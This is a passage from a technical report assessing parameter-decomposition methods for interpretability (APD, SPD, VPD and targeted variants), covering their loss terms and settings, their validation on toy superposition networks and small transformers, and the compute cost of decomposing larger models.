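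where *B* is the number of inputs in the batch. The subcomponents and the importance function then train to lower the error that the search has just raised. Parts with importance 1 are out of its reach, since their masks can only be 1.

An unlimited search would be too strict. The 100 subcomponents above could be superposed circuits, each of which leaks a little noise into the output. Normally this noise has random signs and mostly cancels. But a search that can choose masks for one particular input can line up all the signs and break the output. Training could then prevent this only by marking all 100 circuits as important, which would raise the active count by 100 for reasons that have little to do with what the network uses.

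The signs of such noise vary from input to input, whereas a fault like the lookup table's remainder does damage on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues use this difference. When they evaluate a decomposition, they require the search to find one set of masking numbers that does damage across a whole batch. Running a new search at every training step would take too much compute, so during training they keep one set of numbers from step to step and update it three times per step. The set has one number for every subcomponent at each of the 512 positions in each of the batch's 64 texts. The text in those positions changes at every step, which limits how closely the numbers can fit the noise of any one passage.

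With this shortcut, training might push the persistent numbers to values that do little harm, making the loss misleadingly low. The evaluation therefore starts its search from scratch and runs it for more steps. The language model's decomposition withstands short searches of this kind but not long ones. VPD also keeps the random masks, at equal weight, which prevent training from stalling early on and from sacrificing average accuracy to improve the worst case.

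VPD makes one change purely for efficiency. SPD's layerwise loss needs a separate run of the network for every matrix, which would mean 24 runs per step for the language model. VPD instead picks a random number of matrices at each position, from one to all of them, and masks only those, so it needs a single run.

### Residual weights, frequency and a larger importance function

In SPD the subcomponents only approximately sum to the original weights, and nothing tests whether the mismatch matters. VPD turns the mismatch into an explicit part, the residual weights:

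$$\Delta^l=W^l-\sum_{c}U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^\top$$

The subcomponents and residual weights now sum exactly to the original matrix. This means little by itself, because the residual can have any rank and could contain most of the network. VPD therefore fixes the residual's causal importance at 0 on every input and masks it randomly and adversarially, like any other idle part. The lookup table's −5 is a residual of this kind, and removing any amount of it, in any combination with other idle parts, must now leave the output intact. Another loss keeps the residual small, because any computation in it would be left out of both counts.

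VPD also penalises subcomponents for frequent use. Let $s_c^l$ be the sum of $|g_c^l|^p$ over all positions in a batch, which is roughly the number of positions where the network needs the subcomponent. With *B* texts of *T* tokens each, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{frequency}}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_{l}\sum_{c}s_c^l\,\log_2\!\big(1+s_c^l\big).$$

The frequency penalty grows slightly faster than the number of uses. Before division by *BT*, it is about 25.4 for a subcomponent with 8 uses and about 18.6 in total for two subcomponents with 4 uses each. The penalty therefore favors separating two unrelated mechanisms that happen to fit into one rank-one matrix, whereas the importance loss is the same either way.

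The logarithm can be justified by description length. Storing a subcomponent with *b* bits of precision shifts it from its ideal value by an amount proportional to 2^(−*b*), and the shift does harm each time the network uses the subcomponent. To keep the total harm below a fixed limit, the number of bits must grow with the logarithm of the number of uses. Describing each use separately then takes a total length equal to the number of uses times the number of bits. Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error and are not confident that it is the best choice.

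The frequency penalty also works against the rule on removal. In the one-weight network, the penalty is about 16.8 for a single part with six uses and 6 for six copies with one use each, so taken alone it is lower for the lookup table. Only the reconstruction losses counteract this, so the total count of parts depends on the balance between those losses and the penalty. A decomposition that withstands removal poorly leaves more room for needless splitting.

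The last major change is to the importance function. In SPD, each tiny network receives only the strength of its own subcomponent's response, so it can't account for whether a later layer will discard that response. Bushnaq and colleagues warned that some subcomponents might stay active unnecessarily as a result. VPD replaces all the tiny networks with one transformer, the type of network that underlies most language models. It takes in the activations before all 24 matrices, 27,648 numbers per position, and outputs all 38,912 importances. It can use later positions in the text as well as earlier ones.

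Going by its listed dimensions, this transformer has around 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the entire model under study. A network that large might reproduce the model's output by picking a combination of parts that happens to give the right answer. This would be a problem if the importances served directly as masks. Bushnaq and colleagues report that near-perfect reconstruction is then trivial to achieve by training for it, and that it would not show how the model works. Under random and adversarial masks, the transformer controls only what must stay on. If idle parts are harmless in every combination, its choices can't carry extra information into the output. To the extent that idle parts aren't harmless, its choices could still carry some.

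### The complete loss and the choices behind a count

The full objective has five terms:

$$L_{\text{VPD}}=\beta_1L_{\text{adversarial}}+\beta_2L_{\text{stochastic}}+\beta_3L_{\text{importance}}+\beta_4L_{\text{frequency}}+\beta_5L_{\text{residual}}$$

| Term | Weight for the language model | What it secures |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | 0.5 | Mechanistic faithfulness under damaging combinations of removals |
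| Stochastic reconstruction | 0.5 | Mechanistic faithfulness under typical combinations |
| Importance | 0.0002 | Minimality: few active subcomponents per position |
| Frequency | 0.0001 | Simplicity, together with the limit to rank one |
| Residual | 10,000,000 | Weight faithfulness without help from the residual weights |

Training the decomposition of the language model took 400,000 steps and about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of what the model was trained on. The VPD paper includes a recipe for decomposing other models, and most of the recipe's settings affect the counts.

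The weight on the importance loss affects them most directly and is among the most sensitive settings. Too low a weight leaves too many subcomponents active at once, while too high a weight makes the decomposition collapse and reconstruct the output badly. With the chosen weights and a batch of 32,768 positions, the importance and frequency terms together add about 0.001 to the loss for each use of a subcomponent needed at one position in a hundred. The reconstruction terms have a combined weight of 1, so keeping this subcomponent on lowers the total loss only if it reduces the average reconstruction loss at that position by more than about 0.001. The threshold is 0.0017 for a subcomponent used at every position and 0.0003 for one used once in the batch. The published active count of 205 was obtained with these weights.

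Real networks have interference, so many subcomponents have small effects, and the importance weight determines which of them count. Bushnaq and colleagues observe that any importance weight above zero would select the right decomposition if idle mechanisms had exactly no effect on the output and training had no noise and unlimited numerical precision. The SPD paper offers some guidance for setting the weight. The loss in performance should be close to negligible, the reconstruction error should be no larger than interference could explain, and at least some importances should reach 1 on most inputs. The decomposition should also recover any mechanisms that researchers already know or have planted in the model as a test.

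The importance weight can change the total count too. In the toy network with 100 functions, a weight that was too high made SPD split an output matrix of rank 50 into about 100 subcomponents, with importances well below 1. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this to SPD letting masks fall slightly below zero, which it did to preserve learning signals. When they prevented that, most of the spurious splitting disappeared. It is a little worrying that so small an implementation detail could double a count, and that nobody would have noticed on a network without a known answer.

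The recipe's suggested starting value for the frequency penalty is half the importance weight. Raising the penalty adds to the overall pressure for sparsity, so the importance weight may have to be lowered. Setting the penalty too low tends to produce fewer subcomponents that each serve several unrelated purposes, so their total is misleadingly small.

The exponent *p* determines how closely the importance loss resembles a count. At *p* = 2, an importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss, so reducing it to zero makes little difference. At *p* = 0.4, it adds about 0.4, nearly half as much as an importance of 1. Low exponents come closer to counting but are harder to optimise, so VPD lowers *p* steadily from 2 to 0.4 over the whole run. The active count starts high and falls as *p* does, so a count from an unfinished run is too high. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend leaving this schedule alone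 and adjusting the importance weight instead.

*C* is the maximum number of subcomponents the decomposition can use. If it is too small, some mechanisms are missed or have to share a subcomponent. Any extra subcomponents should die off, and a sharp gap in average importance usually separates them from the ones in use. The recipe reportedly works well when *C* is within about a factor of two of the number the network turns out to need. The main run started with 38,912 subcomponents, about four times the 9,972 it ended up using. The results are not very sensitive to *C*, so users can err on the high side, which is an advantage over a transcoder's dictionary size.

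The residual penalty needs little tuning. Users can raise it tenfold at a time until the subcomponents alone, with nothing removed, reproduce the original output almost perfectly. The size of the importance function has been studied less. The suggested size in the recipe is between half and twice as many layers as the model under study, with a larger function for a larger model. If the function is too weak to detect idle subcomponents, the count of active ones would presumably be too high, because keeping a subcomponent on is the safe choice when its importance is uncertain.

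The learning rate of the adversarial search is one of the three settings that usually need the most work, along with the ordinary learning rate and the importance weight. Deeper models may also need more than three search updates per training step, with each update made smaller. The recipe doesn't specify how the strength of the search changes the active count, but a stronger search should raise it, because it finds more combinations of supposedly idle parts that damage the output. Training must then either reshape those parts or mark more of them as important. A weak search permits a low count that would not hold up under a stronger one, while a search strong enough to exploit random interference would push the count above the number of mechanisms most people would say are in use.

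## Checking the method on networks with known mechanisms

Testing the method on networks with known mechanisms shows whether it counts mechanisms correctly. It can split one mechanism into several parts or combine several mechanisms into one part. A good set of test networks therefore includes some that split into many small mechanisms and some with matrices that do not split.

The "known" mechanisms are inferred for every test network except one hand-coded network in the appendix to the APD paper. Researchers trained the others in the ordinary way, then worked out from the task and the weights what the mechanisms should be. Their answer for one family of networks has turned out to be doubtful.

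### Five inputs in two dimensions

The simplest test network is the toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues published in 2022 in the online Transformer Circuits Thread. It squeezes five numbers into two dimensions and tries to get all five back:

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b)$$

The matrix *W* has two rows and five columns, so each input has its own direction in the plane, given by its column. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and most of them are zero at any one time. After training, the columns often form a regular polygon. If they form a perfect pentagon and each has length 1, neighbouring columns are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while non-neighbouring columns are 144 degrees apart and have a dot product of −0.81.

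If only the first input is on, at full strength, the five outputs before the bias are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 on each output brings the first down to 0.69 and the rest to zero or below, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Making the network's columns about 20 percent longer and scaling the bias to match would restore the 0.69 to 1.

Braun and colleagues treat the five columns of *W* as the mechanisms. Each part is a rank-one matrix that contains one column of *W* and zeros elsewhere, and the five parts sum to *W*. Two rank-one matrices could also sum to *W*, because its rank is two. But two parts can line up with at most two of the five columns, so at best two inputs need one part each and the other three need both. If each input is on equally often, the split into two uses an average of 1.6 parts per input, compared with 1 for the split into five. In APD's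 description-length formula, with 8 bits per contribution, the split into two takes 14.4 bits per input and the split into five takes 10.3.

The unneeded parts must also be removable. When only the first input is on, the second part does nothing on the way into the plane, because it reads an input of zero. On the way out it picks up 0.31 from the first input's direction. With a mask *m*, the second output is ReLU(0.31*m* − 0.31), which is zero for every *m* between 0 and 1. For the third part the output is ReLU(−0.81*m* − 0.31), which is also always zero. All four idle parts can therefore be removed by any amount and in any combination. Without the bias, the second output would be 0.31*m*, which changes with the mask, and the second part would count as needed. (APD and SPD do not decompose biases. They treat them as a separate part that is always on.)

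One part per active input is not enough when two inputs that are not neighbours are on together. With the first and third at full strength, each nearly cancels the other, and both outputs are zero. The second output, which lies between them, is 0.62 before the bias and 0.31 after it, although its own input is off. A decomposition has to reproduce this mistake by the network. The second output is ReLU(0.62*m* − 0.31), so the second part is needed, and two inputs require three parts. One part per active input is therefore only approximately the right answer, and the approximation holds because the data are sparse enough to make such pairs rare.

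Braun and colleagues score a decomposition by matching each column of *W* to the component whose corresponding column is closest to it in direction. They average the cosines of the angles between matched columns, which gives 1 for a perfect match, and separately average the ratios of their lengths. Bushnaq and colleagues use the same scores for SPD.

| Network | Method | Direction match | Length ratio |
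|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs in 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 inputs in 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs in 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 inputs in 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an identity matrix inserted | SPD | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an identity matrix inserted | SPD | 1.000 | 1.031 |

Both methods find the directions, but only SPD gets the lengths about right. SPD also gets the count right. Bushnaq and colleagues gave it 20 subcomponents for the five-input network, and five came to match the columns and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

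The scores alone would not establish this. If APD left *W* as a single component, both scores would be a perfect 1, because every column would match itself. Plots of the separate components rule that out. SPD can't get perfect scores this way, because its components are rank-one matrices, and the columns of a rank-one matrix all lie along one line and can't match five different directions.

APD was also fragile. Braun and colleagues got it to work on the five-input network only by computing the attributions from the components instead of the original network, a change that did not help anywhere else. SPD succeeded with different random seeds and needed less tuning.

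### A mechanism that does not split

Bushnaq and colleagues then made the test harder by inserting an identity matrix *I* in the middle of the network:

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top I\,W x+b)$$

The identity matrix passes the hidden numbers on unchanged. Five directions go through it, so a method that splits too readily might find five parts. The correct decomposition is one mechanism of rank two that every input uses.

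In the pentagon, splitting the identity into five parts would be wrong because every input would need all five, whereas a split into two needs only two. The five parts would be rank-one pieces, each of which projects the hidden vector onto the direction of one column and scales the result to 40 percent. When only the first input is on, its own piece returns 40 percent of the hidden vector, and the other four supply the rest. Removing those four would cut the first output from 0.69 to 0.09.

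Each piece at full strength would be sufficient for its own input, but five of them add up to 2.5 times the identity. The decomposition would then need a remainder of −1.5 times the identity, marked as idle. Partly removing this remainder would corrupt the output, just as partly removing a lookup table's remainder does.

SPD found two subcomponents for the identity matrix and five for *W*. In the larger network, it found 10 and 40, respectively. APD failed to recover the right mechanisms in these networks. SPD can therefore show when a mechanism does not split, which a method that only rewarded fine division could not do.

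However, it returns this answer in subcomponents, and a single mechanism can be split across several of them. In the larger network, one active input needs 11 of the 50 subcomponents (one for the input and ten for the identity) but only 2 of the 41 mechanisms. Someone who did not know which subcomponents belonged together would overstate the number of active mechanisms more than fivefold. The count of 205 active subcomponents in the VPD language model could be inflated in the same way.

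### More functions than neurons

Elhage and colleagues had also shown that a network can perform simple calculations, such as taking absolute values, on inputs in superposition. To test APD on something similar, Braun and colleagues built a network that has to compute more functions than it has neurons.

The network takes 100 inputs between −1 and 1, few of them nonzero. A fixed random embedding gives each input a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads from this space through a matrix *W*_in and writes back to it through a matrix *W*_out. A residual connection adds the original vector to the layer's output, and the transposed embedding maps the sum to 100 outputs. The target for each input *x* is *x* + ReLU(*x*). The residual connection is meant to supply *x*, which leaves the 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions.

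The trained network had a lower error than the obvious solution, which gives 50 functions one neuron each and ignores the other 50. Each function appeared to use several neurons.

APD started with 130 components, to allow for some becoming inactive during training, and found one for each of the 100 functions. Braun and colleagues tested these by removing a random half of all the components. The output barely changed when the removed half excluded the components that matched the active inputs, but the error was large when it included them. Within each condition, the errors formed two clusters because some components also partly computed a second function.

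SPD split *W*_in into 100 subcomponents, each of which connected one input to the neurons with almost the same weights as the original network. It split *W*_out into 50 subcomponents that activated together, so they form a single component of rank 50. APD instead found about 100 separate parts.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they were originally unsure which answer was right for *W*_out. They prefer SPD's answer because none of its parts serves two purposes, the parts match the original neurons more closely, and it seems to agree with theoretical work that was then unpublished. The pentagon suggests another reason. In the pentagon, a bias and a ReLU remove the interference from idle parts, but no ReLU comes after *W*_out. If *W*_out were split into 100 pieces that read overlapping patterns of only 50 neurons, the idle pieces would add their interference directly to the output.

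So SPD's answer is probably correct. But that answer helped establish what the correct answer for *W*_out was, so *W*_out can't count as an independent check on SPD.

Other networks spread the same kind of task over several layers. One computes 100 functions with two layers of 25 neurons each, and another computes 102 functions with three layers of 17. SPD recovered one component per function, each involving neurons in every layer, plus one output component that also spans the layers and has rank 50 or 51. APD worked on two layers, although more of its components served two functions than in the single-layer network. It struggled with deeper networks. SPD's results on these networks varied with the random seed. In the two-layer network, its components connected to the neurons slightly too strongly, and Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain why.

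### Did the network compute in superposition?

Braun and colleagues called this task "compressed computation" because they suspected that it might differ from computation in superposition. They had noticed that the solutions seemed to depend less on input sparsity than theory would suggest. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the network's advantage to a flaw in its design, an argument they first made in a June 2025 post with the same title. One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, is also a co-author of the APD paper.

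The flaw is in the residual connection. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not exactly perpendicular, and two of them typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in size. The residual connection therefore delivers each input with a little of every other active input mixed in. The neurons have to supply the ReLU functions and also correct this leakage, so their actual target is

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx,\qquad M=I-W_E^\top W_E,$$

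where *W*_E is the embedding, with one column per input, and *M* is the mixing matrix.

One would expect the extra task to make things harder, but Bhagat and colleagues found the opposite. Their baseline is the solution that computes 50 functions and ignores the rest. For an active input spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mean squared error on an ignored function is

$$\frac12\int_0^1x^2\,dx=\frac16,$$

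so the average over all functions is 1/12, or 0.083. When they set *M* to zero and trained on sparse inputs, the network did not beat this baseline. With random mixing matrices of increasing size, the loss fell steadily until the entries were about 0.03 in size, then rose again at larger sizes.

The mixing might still have only helped training find a solution that also worked without it. To check, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing, then continued training it on targets without mixing. The loss went straight back to the baseline.

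A likely explanation uses the identity ReLU(*x*) = *x*/2 + |*x*|/2. In the directions where *M* is negative, it cancels part of the *x*/2 term, so a network can neglect those directions with little loss and use its 50 neurons for the rest. The trained weights fit this explanation, since they read and write mostly in the 50-dimensional space where *M* is positive. Bhagat and colleagues have not worked out the whole mechanism, though. The weights they built by hand from the mixing matrix beat the baseline but not the trained network.

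I find no sign that SPD's developers dispute this. Bushnaq and colleagues refer readers to the 2025 post for more on how the network may perform its task.

The criticism weakens the calibration because it removes the evidence that SPD can count functions that share neurons. The decompositions may still describe the trained network accurately. The 100 subcomponents of *W*_in do not supply the missing evidence. The input directions are linearly independent, so for any *W*_in one can write down 100 rank-one parts that each respond to one input and give exactly zero for the other 99. A count of 100 shows that the network reacts to all 100 inputs, where the baseline solution would have given 50, but it doesn't show how the neurons compute the functions.

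Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, made a better test network by removing the residual connection and training on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Suppose a network can either compute one function exactly and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.7. The mean squared errors are almost equal, at 0.5 and 0.49, but the mean fourth powers are 0.5 and 0.24. The fourth power therefore favours computing every function moderately well.

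When trained on the squared error, their network still computed half the functions and ignored the rest, but with every exponent above 2 that they tried, it spread the error almost evenly over all 100 functions. The network trained on the fourth-power loss reached about 1/28 of the baseline's loss. It had no mixing matrix, so sharing neurons is the only plausible source of the gain.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out most of the mechanism. Each function has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that its input switches on, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When they moved one function's activation values onto the neurons of another function's codeword of the same length, the second function's output was always the strongest. A description consisting of the codewords and three numbers has a loss within 13 percent of the trained network's.

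They intend to test APD and SPD on this network but had not reported any results when they published in July 2026. They will first need to decide which decomposition of the output matrix is correct, because understanding the weights well does not automatically give the number of mechanisms. The matrix is close to a single linear map that inverts the whole input matrix, which suggests one component of rank 50. It also reads each function from roughly the neurons in that function's codeword, which suggests 100 components.

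### A two-step circuit in a small transformer

None of these networks uses attention, which language models depend on. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted SPD to transformers and tried it on a toy version of induction, the skill of continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. (They also applied it to two sentences in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI.)

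Each sequence in the toy task consists of random tokens from a vocabulary of 128, with a special token inserted at a random place and again at the end. The network has to output the token that followed the first special token. Christensen and Smith trained a transformer with two layers, each containing a single attention head and nothing else.

The expected circuit has two steps. In the first layer, the token to be copied attends to the special token just before it, which marks it as the token that follows. In the second layer, the final special token attends to the marked token and copies its identity. In attention, the query and key matrices determine which positions a token draws on, and the value matrix determines what it takes from them.

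SPD kept one subcomponent in each of the three first-layer matrices, one in each of the second layer's query and key matrices, and 11 in its value matrix. They were active mostly at the positions where the circuit needs them. The first layer's key subcomponent appears to match each token with the position after it. When Christensen and Smith withheld position information from the query of the token to be copied, its attention to the special token fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

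Five of the six matrices gave the expected answer. For the 11 value subcomponents, there was no known answer to compare with. Christensen and Smith suggest that one direction cannot carry the identity of 128 different tokens, which must be right, but that does not show that 11 is the correct number. On average, about five of the 11 were active at the relevant position, so they do not behave like one mechanism that is always on. They are also far too few for each token to have its own mechanism.

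The reconstruction was also less accurate inside the network than at its output. With the idle parts removed, the output stayed very close to the original, but the KL divergence between the original and reconstructed attention patterns was 0.385 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second. The first-layer mismatch may be harmless, because the task needs that layer's attention at only one position and SPD can discard the rest. Christensen and Smith acknowledge that ground truth is hard to establish even for small transformers and that most of their evidence comes from ablations.

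The task is also a limited test of sparsity, because every sequence requires the same circuit. The small counts show that SPD can locate a circuit, but not that it can separate the circuits that different inputs use.

### What the toy networks lack

Real text differs from the toy data in ways that could change the counts. For example, the toy inputs switch on independently. Suppose instead that two inputs come on together, at equal strength, 90 percent of the time, and one comes on alone the other 10 percent. With one part per input, an average of 1.9 parts are active. With one part that reads the inputs' sum and another that reads their difference, the average is 1.1, because the difference is usually zero. The second split therefore scores better on minimality, even if the network's designer intended one mechanism per input.

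Hierarchy creates a similar problem. A matrix might write "animal" for each of ten animals, and also write which animal it is. One decomposition has a shared animal part and ten specific parts, with two active at a time. Another includes the animal direction in each of the ten specific parts, so only one is active at a time. Both sum to the same matrix, and inactive parts contribute nothing to the output in either, so both pass the removal test. The importance loss is lower for the second, which has no separate part for the shared mechanism.

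The always-active mechanisms in the toy networks are all simple and linear, and each has its own matrix. In a language model, a single matrix may combine an always-active mechanism with thousands that are rarely active. Nobody has shown that SPD can separate them in a network with known mechanisms.

The toy networks have no rare mechanisms. Each function in the 100-function network is needed on 1 percent of inputs, or about 20 times in a batch of 2,048. A fact that a language model needs once in a million tokens would appear in only about one in 30 of the batches that VPD uses. The method might find the mechanism for such a fact, merge it with another, or leave it in the residual weights, and the toy results don't show which is most likely. If most of a large model's mechanisms are rare, the total count of its mechanisms is the figure these experiments support least.

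## Applying the test to larger pretrained models

According to *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, by Antoine Vigouroux and Lee Sharkey, VPD's four-layer model was still the largest fully decomposed model in July 2026. To study larger models, some researchers have looked at only a few inputs or one kind of text, and others have relaxed the requirements that the parts have to meet. These shortcuts save a great deal of computation, but they change what the counts mean.

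### Two sentences in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith applied SPD to GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, using a dataset of two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". GPT-2 correctly predicts the last word of each.

Christensen and Smith had to change SPD in two ways. In the original method, the importance of a subcomponent depends only on the activations at one position. If a text mentions a river bank and then a bank manager, a subcomponent may get the same importance at both occurrences of "bank", although the later one probably matters more for predicting the next word. Christensen and Smith let the importance function use activations at other positions too. The second change deals with the shortage of data. Most subcomponents are inactive on both training sentences, so training can use them to build a new, smaller circuit that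 gives the right answers by a different method from the original model's. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith masked only a random subset of layers at a time, so that the subcomponents had to work alongside the original weights in the other layers.

Christensen and Smith found 96 active subcomponents, which they describe as a 99 percent reduction in size compared with the whole model. Of the three in the first layer's MLP (the block of ordinary neurons), two were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". They then edited the original matrices, deleting whatever each matrix passed from a subcomponent's reading direction to its writing direction. The probability of the correct sport dropped sharply, while unrelated examples changed little. The edited model could still name Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf.

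Christensen and Smith suggest that some facts originate in the first MLP layer. The edits support only the weaker claim that information about the name passes through that layer on its way to the answer. Christensen and Smith cite earlier work showing that one can edit a fact in a place where the network does not store it.

They did not search for damaging combinations of removals, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out. The count also leaves out some attention. If a head's query and key matrices have no active subcomponents, all its attention scores are zero, and the head still spreads its attention evenly over the text. Christensen and Smith mention this caveat and decline to compare their 96 with the results of pruning methods. (Bushnaq and colleagues describe the work as a decomposition of a single layer, but Christensen and Smith compare their count with the whole model.)

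A more basic problem is that two sentences contain only about a dozen token positions, so each matrix *W* receives only about a dozen activation vectors, *x*₁ to *x*_n. If these vectors are linearly independent, one can write down a piece for each, as for the 100 inputs of the toy network:

$$P_i=(Wx_i)\,v_i^\top,\qquad v_i\cdot x_i=1,\qquad v_i\cdot x_j=0\ \text{ for } j\neq i.$$

At each position, one piece gives the exact output of the matrix, while the other pieces and the residual weights give zero. This decomposition has one active piece per matrix at each position and passes every removal test on the two sentences, regardless of how the network works inside. So a low count of active pieces on a handful of inputs is not evidence of modularity.

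### Recovering the mechanisms of one behaviour

Decomposing a model on narrow data also leaves the parts' effects on other inputs undetermined. Take the small matrix *W* from the start of this report, which turns (1, 0) into (2, 1) and (0, 1) into (1, 2). Suppose we decompose it only on (1, 0). A piece that reads along (1, *t*) and writes (2, 1) gives the correct output for every value of *t*. But removing this piece from *W* shifts the output on (0, 1) by −*t* times (2, 1). Because the training data don't include (0, 1), *t* can take any value, and an edit that looks precise on the target data could do damage on other inputs.

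Vigouroux and Sharkey solve this by training on two streams of text. The target text contains the behaviour they want to explain, and the general text is a sample of the model's general training data. On the target text, an adversary can remove any amount of the residual weights, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output by themselves. On the general text, the residual stays fully on, and the subcomponents have to be removable unless their importance is high. The importance loss applies to both streams.

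In the example, (0, 1) now belongs to the general text. With the residual on and the piece removed, the output is correct only if *t* is zero. Training could instead mark the piece as important on (0, 1), but the importance loss penalizes that. Training will therefore probably set *t* = 0, which gives the coordinate split that a full decomposition would find. Mechanisms that only the general text uses can stay in the residual without penalty, so the method doesn't have to decompose the whole network.

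In the 100-function toy network, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three inputs and recovered the three matching parts of the input matrix. Training converged in about 500 steps, compared with 2,500 for the full decomposition.

Vigouroux and Sharkey then extracted the parts that VPD's four-layer model uses for CSS, the language that describes the appearance of web pages. This took about 7 percent of the compute of the full decomposition because the run had an eighth as many training steps, fewer subcomponents and a much smaller importance function. They found 1,638 subcomponents, with an average of about 90 active per token. The mean KL divergence under adversarial removal was 0.45, which they say matches or beats the full decomposition.

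A model built from these 1,638 parts alone still predicted CSS fairly well, with a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original. On every other language tested, the divergence was at least 2. On English text, the reduced model tended to predict "the" repeatedly. Many of the parts are also used for other kinds of text, so removing all of them would damage more than CSS prediction. But some are very specific. One is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, and removing it left predictions on other languages essentially unchanged.

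The largest model in the paper has 12 layers and 85 million weights outside its embedding tables, about the size of GPT-2 small. The decomposition targeted two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". It found 248 subcomponents. Removing the ones specific to either line erased that completion, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model on the two lines alone, without general text, removing any of the parts had heavy side effects.

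They also swapped the writing directions of two pairs of subcomponents, after rescaling them. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its other predictions barely changed. This is good evidence that the subcomponents correspond to real connections in the network, because training did not optimise for such swaps and these were the only two pairs they tried. The result shows that the network has separable machinery for at least one memorised association, though a short, fixed phrase is an easy case.

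### Why targeted counts do not add up to a total

The subcomponent counts are much harder to interpret than the edits. Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed the four-layer model on the two Python lines and found 77 subcomponents, but the same two lines activate 1,708 in its full decomposition.

They attribute the difference to merging. If two subcomponents of a matrix always respond together and by the same amounts on the target text, one rank-one piece can replace both. Similarly, in the toy network with the rank-two identity matrix, targeting a single input recovers only the one piece of the identity that this input passes through.

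The construction for GPT-2 small gives an idea of how far merging can go. The two Python lines have three tokens each and both begin with "import", so each matrix receives only five different activation vectors. Five pieces per matrix are enough to reproduce its outputs for those vectors exactly, so 120 are enough for the model's 24 matrices. The count of 77 is not far below this number, which follows from algebra alone. For the 12-layer model, with 72 matrices, the same calculation gives 360, and the method found 248.

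Adding up the counts for many targets would not give a total either. The same mechanism might appear as one merged piece in one run and as several in another, and nobody has a reliable way to match them across broad targets. Matching works reasonably well for closely related targets. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model on each Python line separately and found strong matches for 69 of the 77 joint subcomponents. Of these, 18 matched only the numpy run, 19 only the pandas run, and 32 both. But covering everything the model can do would take a great many targets, and whatever they missed would remain uncounted in the residual.

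Targeted counts may also be too low because backup mechanisms can end up in the residual. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested for this by removing each subcomponent twice, once from the full model and once from a model containing only the active parts. If removal does much more harm in the reduced model, the full model probably has a backup. As a control, they trained a toy network to do the same copying task in two separate layers, and the test correctly detected that the decomposition had missed duplicates. The two-line decomposition of the 12-layer model seemed complete, but the CSS decomposition showed preliminary signs of missing some backups. The test works for only a small fraction of subcomponents, so it doesn't show how many backups are missing.

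### What a full decomposition costs

A total count for a large model would need something like the full VPD procedure, which takes a lot of compute even for the four-layer model. Each training step involves one run of the original model, one forward and backward run of the importance function, and four forward and backward runs of the decomposed model, one for the random masks and three for the adversarial search.

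The appendix to the targeted-recovery paper gives rules for estimating compute, such as counting a backward pass as two forward passes. By these rules, VPD needed roughly 7 billion arithmetic operations per token, nearly half of them for the importance function, while training the same model normally takes about 0.4 billion. VPD used a quarter as many tokens as training did, so it took between four and five times as much compute overall. This estimate is rough, but it may explain why nobody has tried VPD on a frontier model.

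Memory is also a constraint. If the four-layer model's ratios held, decomposing a model with 8 billion parameters would require around 30 billion numbers for the subcomponents and more than 60 billion for the importance function. The optimiser would need additional memory for each of these numbers. A better design for the importance function could reduce memory use considerably, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect that one exists.

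How memory grows with model size depends on how the number of subcomponents grows. Storing *C* subcomponents of a square matrix of width *d* takes 2*Cd* numbers. If *C* only has to grow in proportion to *d*, storage grows at the same rate as the weights. But if the number of mechanisms grows in proportion to the number of weights, *C* has to grow in proportion to *d*², so doubling the width would quadruple the weights and multiply the storage by eight. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

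Any extra adversarial steps for a deeper model increase the compute required, because each step needs another forward and backward pass through the entire decomposed network.

### Gating weights with a sparse code

Cao and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by training each matrix's decomposition to reproduce that matrix's output rather than the whole network's. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), attaches a weight decomposition to a sparse autoencoder.

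The autoencoder reads the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. It turns this vector, *r*_t at token *t*, into a code with one entry per subcomponent. Only 32 entries per token are nonzero on average. Each entry has two jobs. It represents a feature of the activations, which helps to reconstruct *r*_t, and it switches one subcomponent of the weight matrix on or off. If *s*_c(*r*_t) is 1 when entry *c* is nonzero and 0 otherwise, the reconstructed output of the matrix is

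$$\hat y_t=\sum_{c=1}^{C}s_c(r_t)\,u_c\,(v_c\cdot x_t).$$

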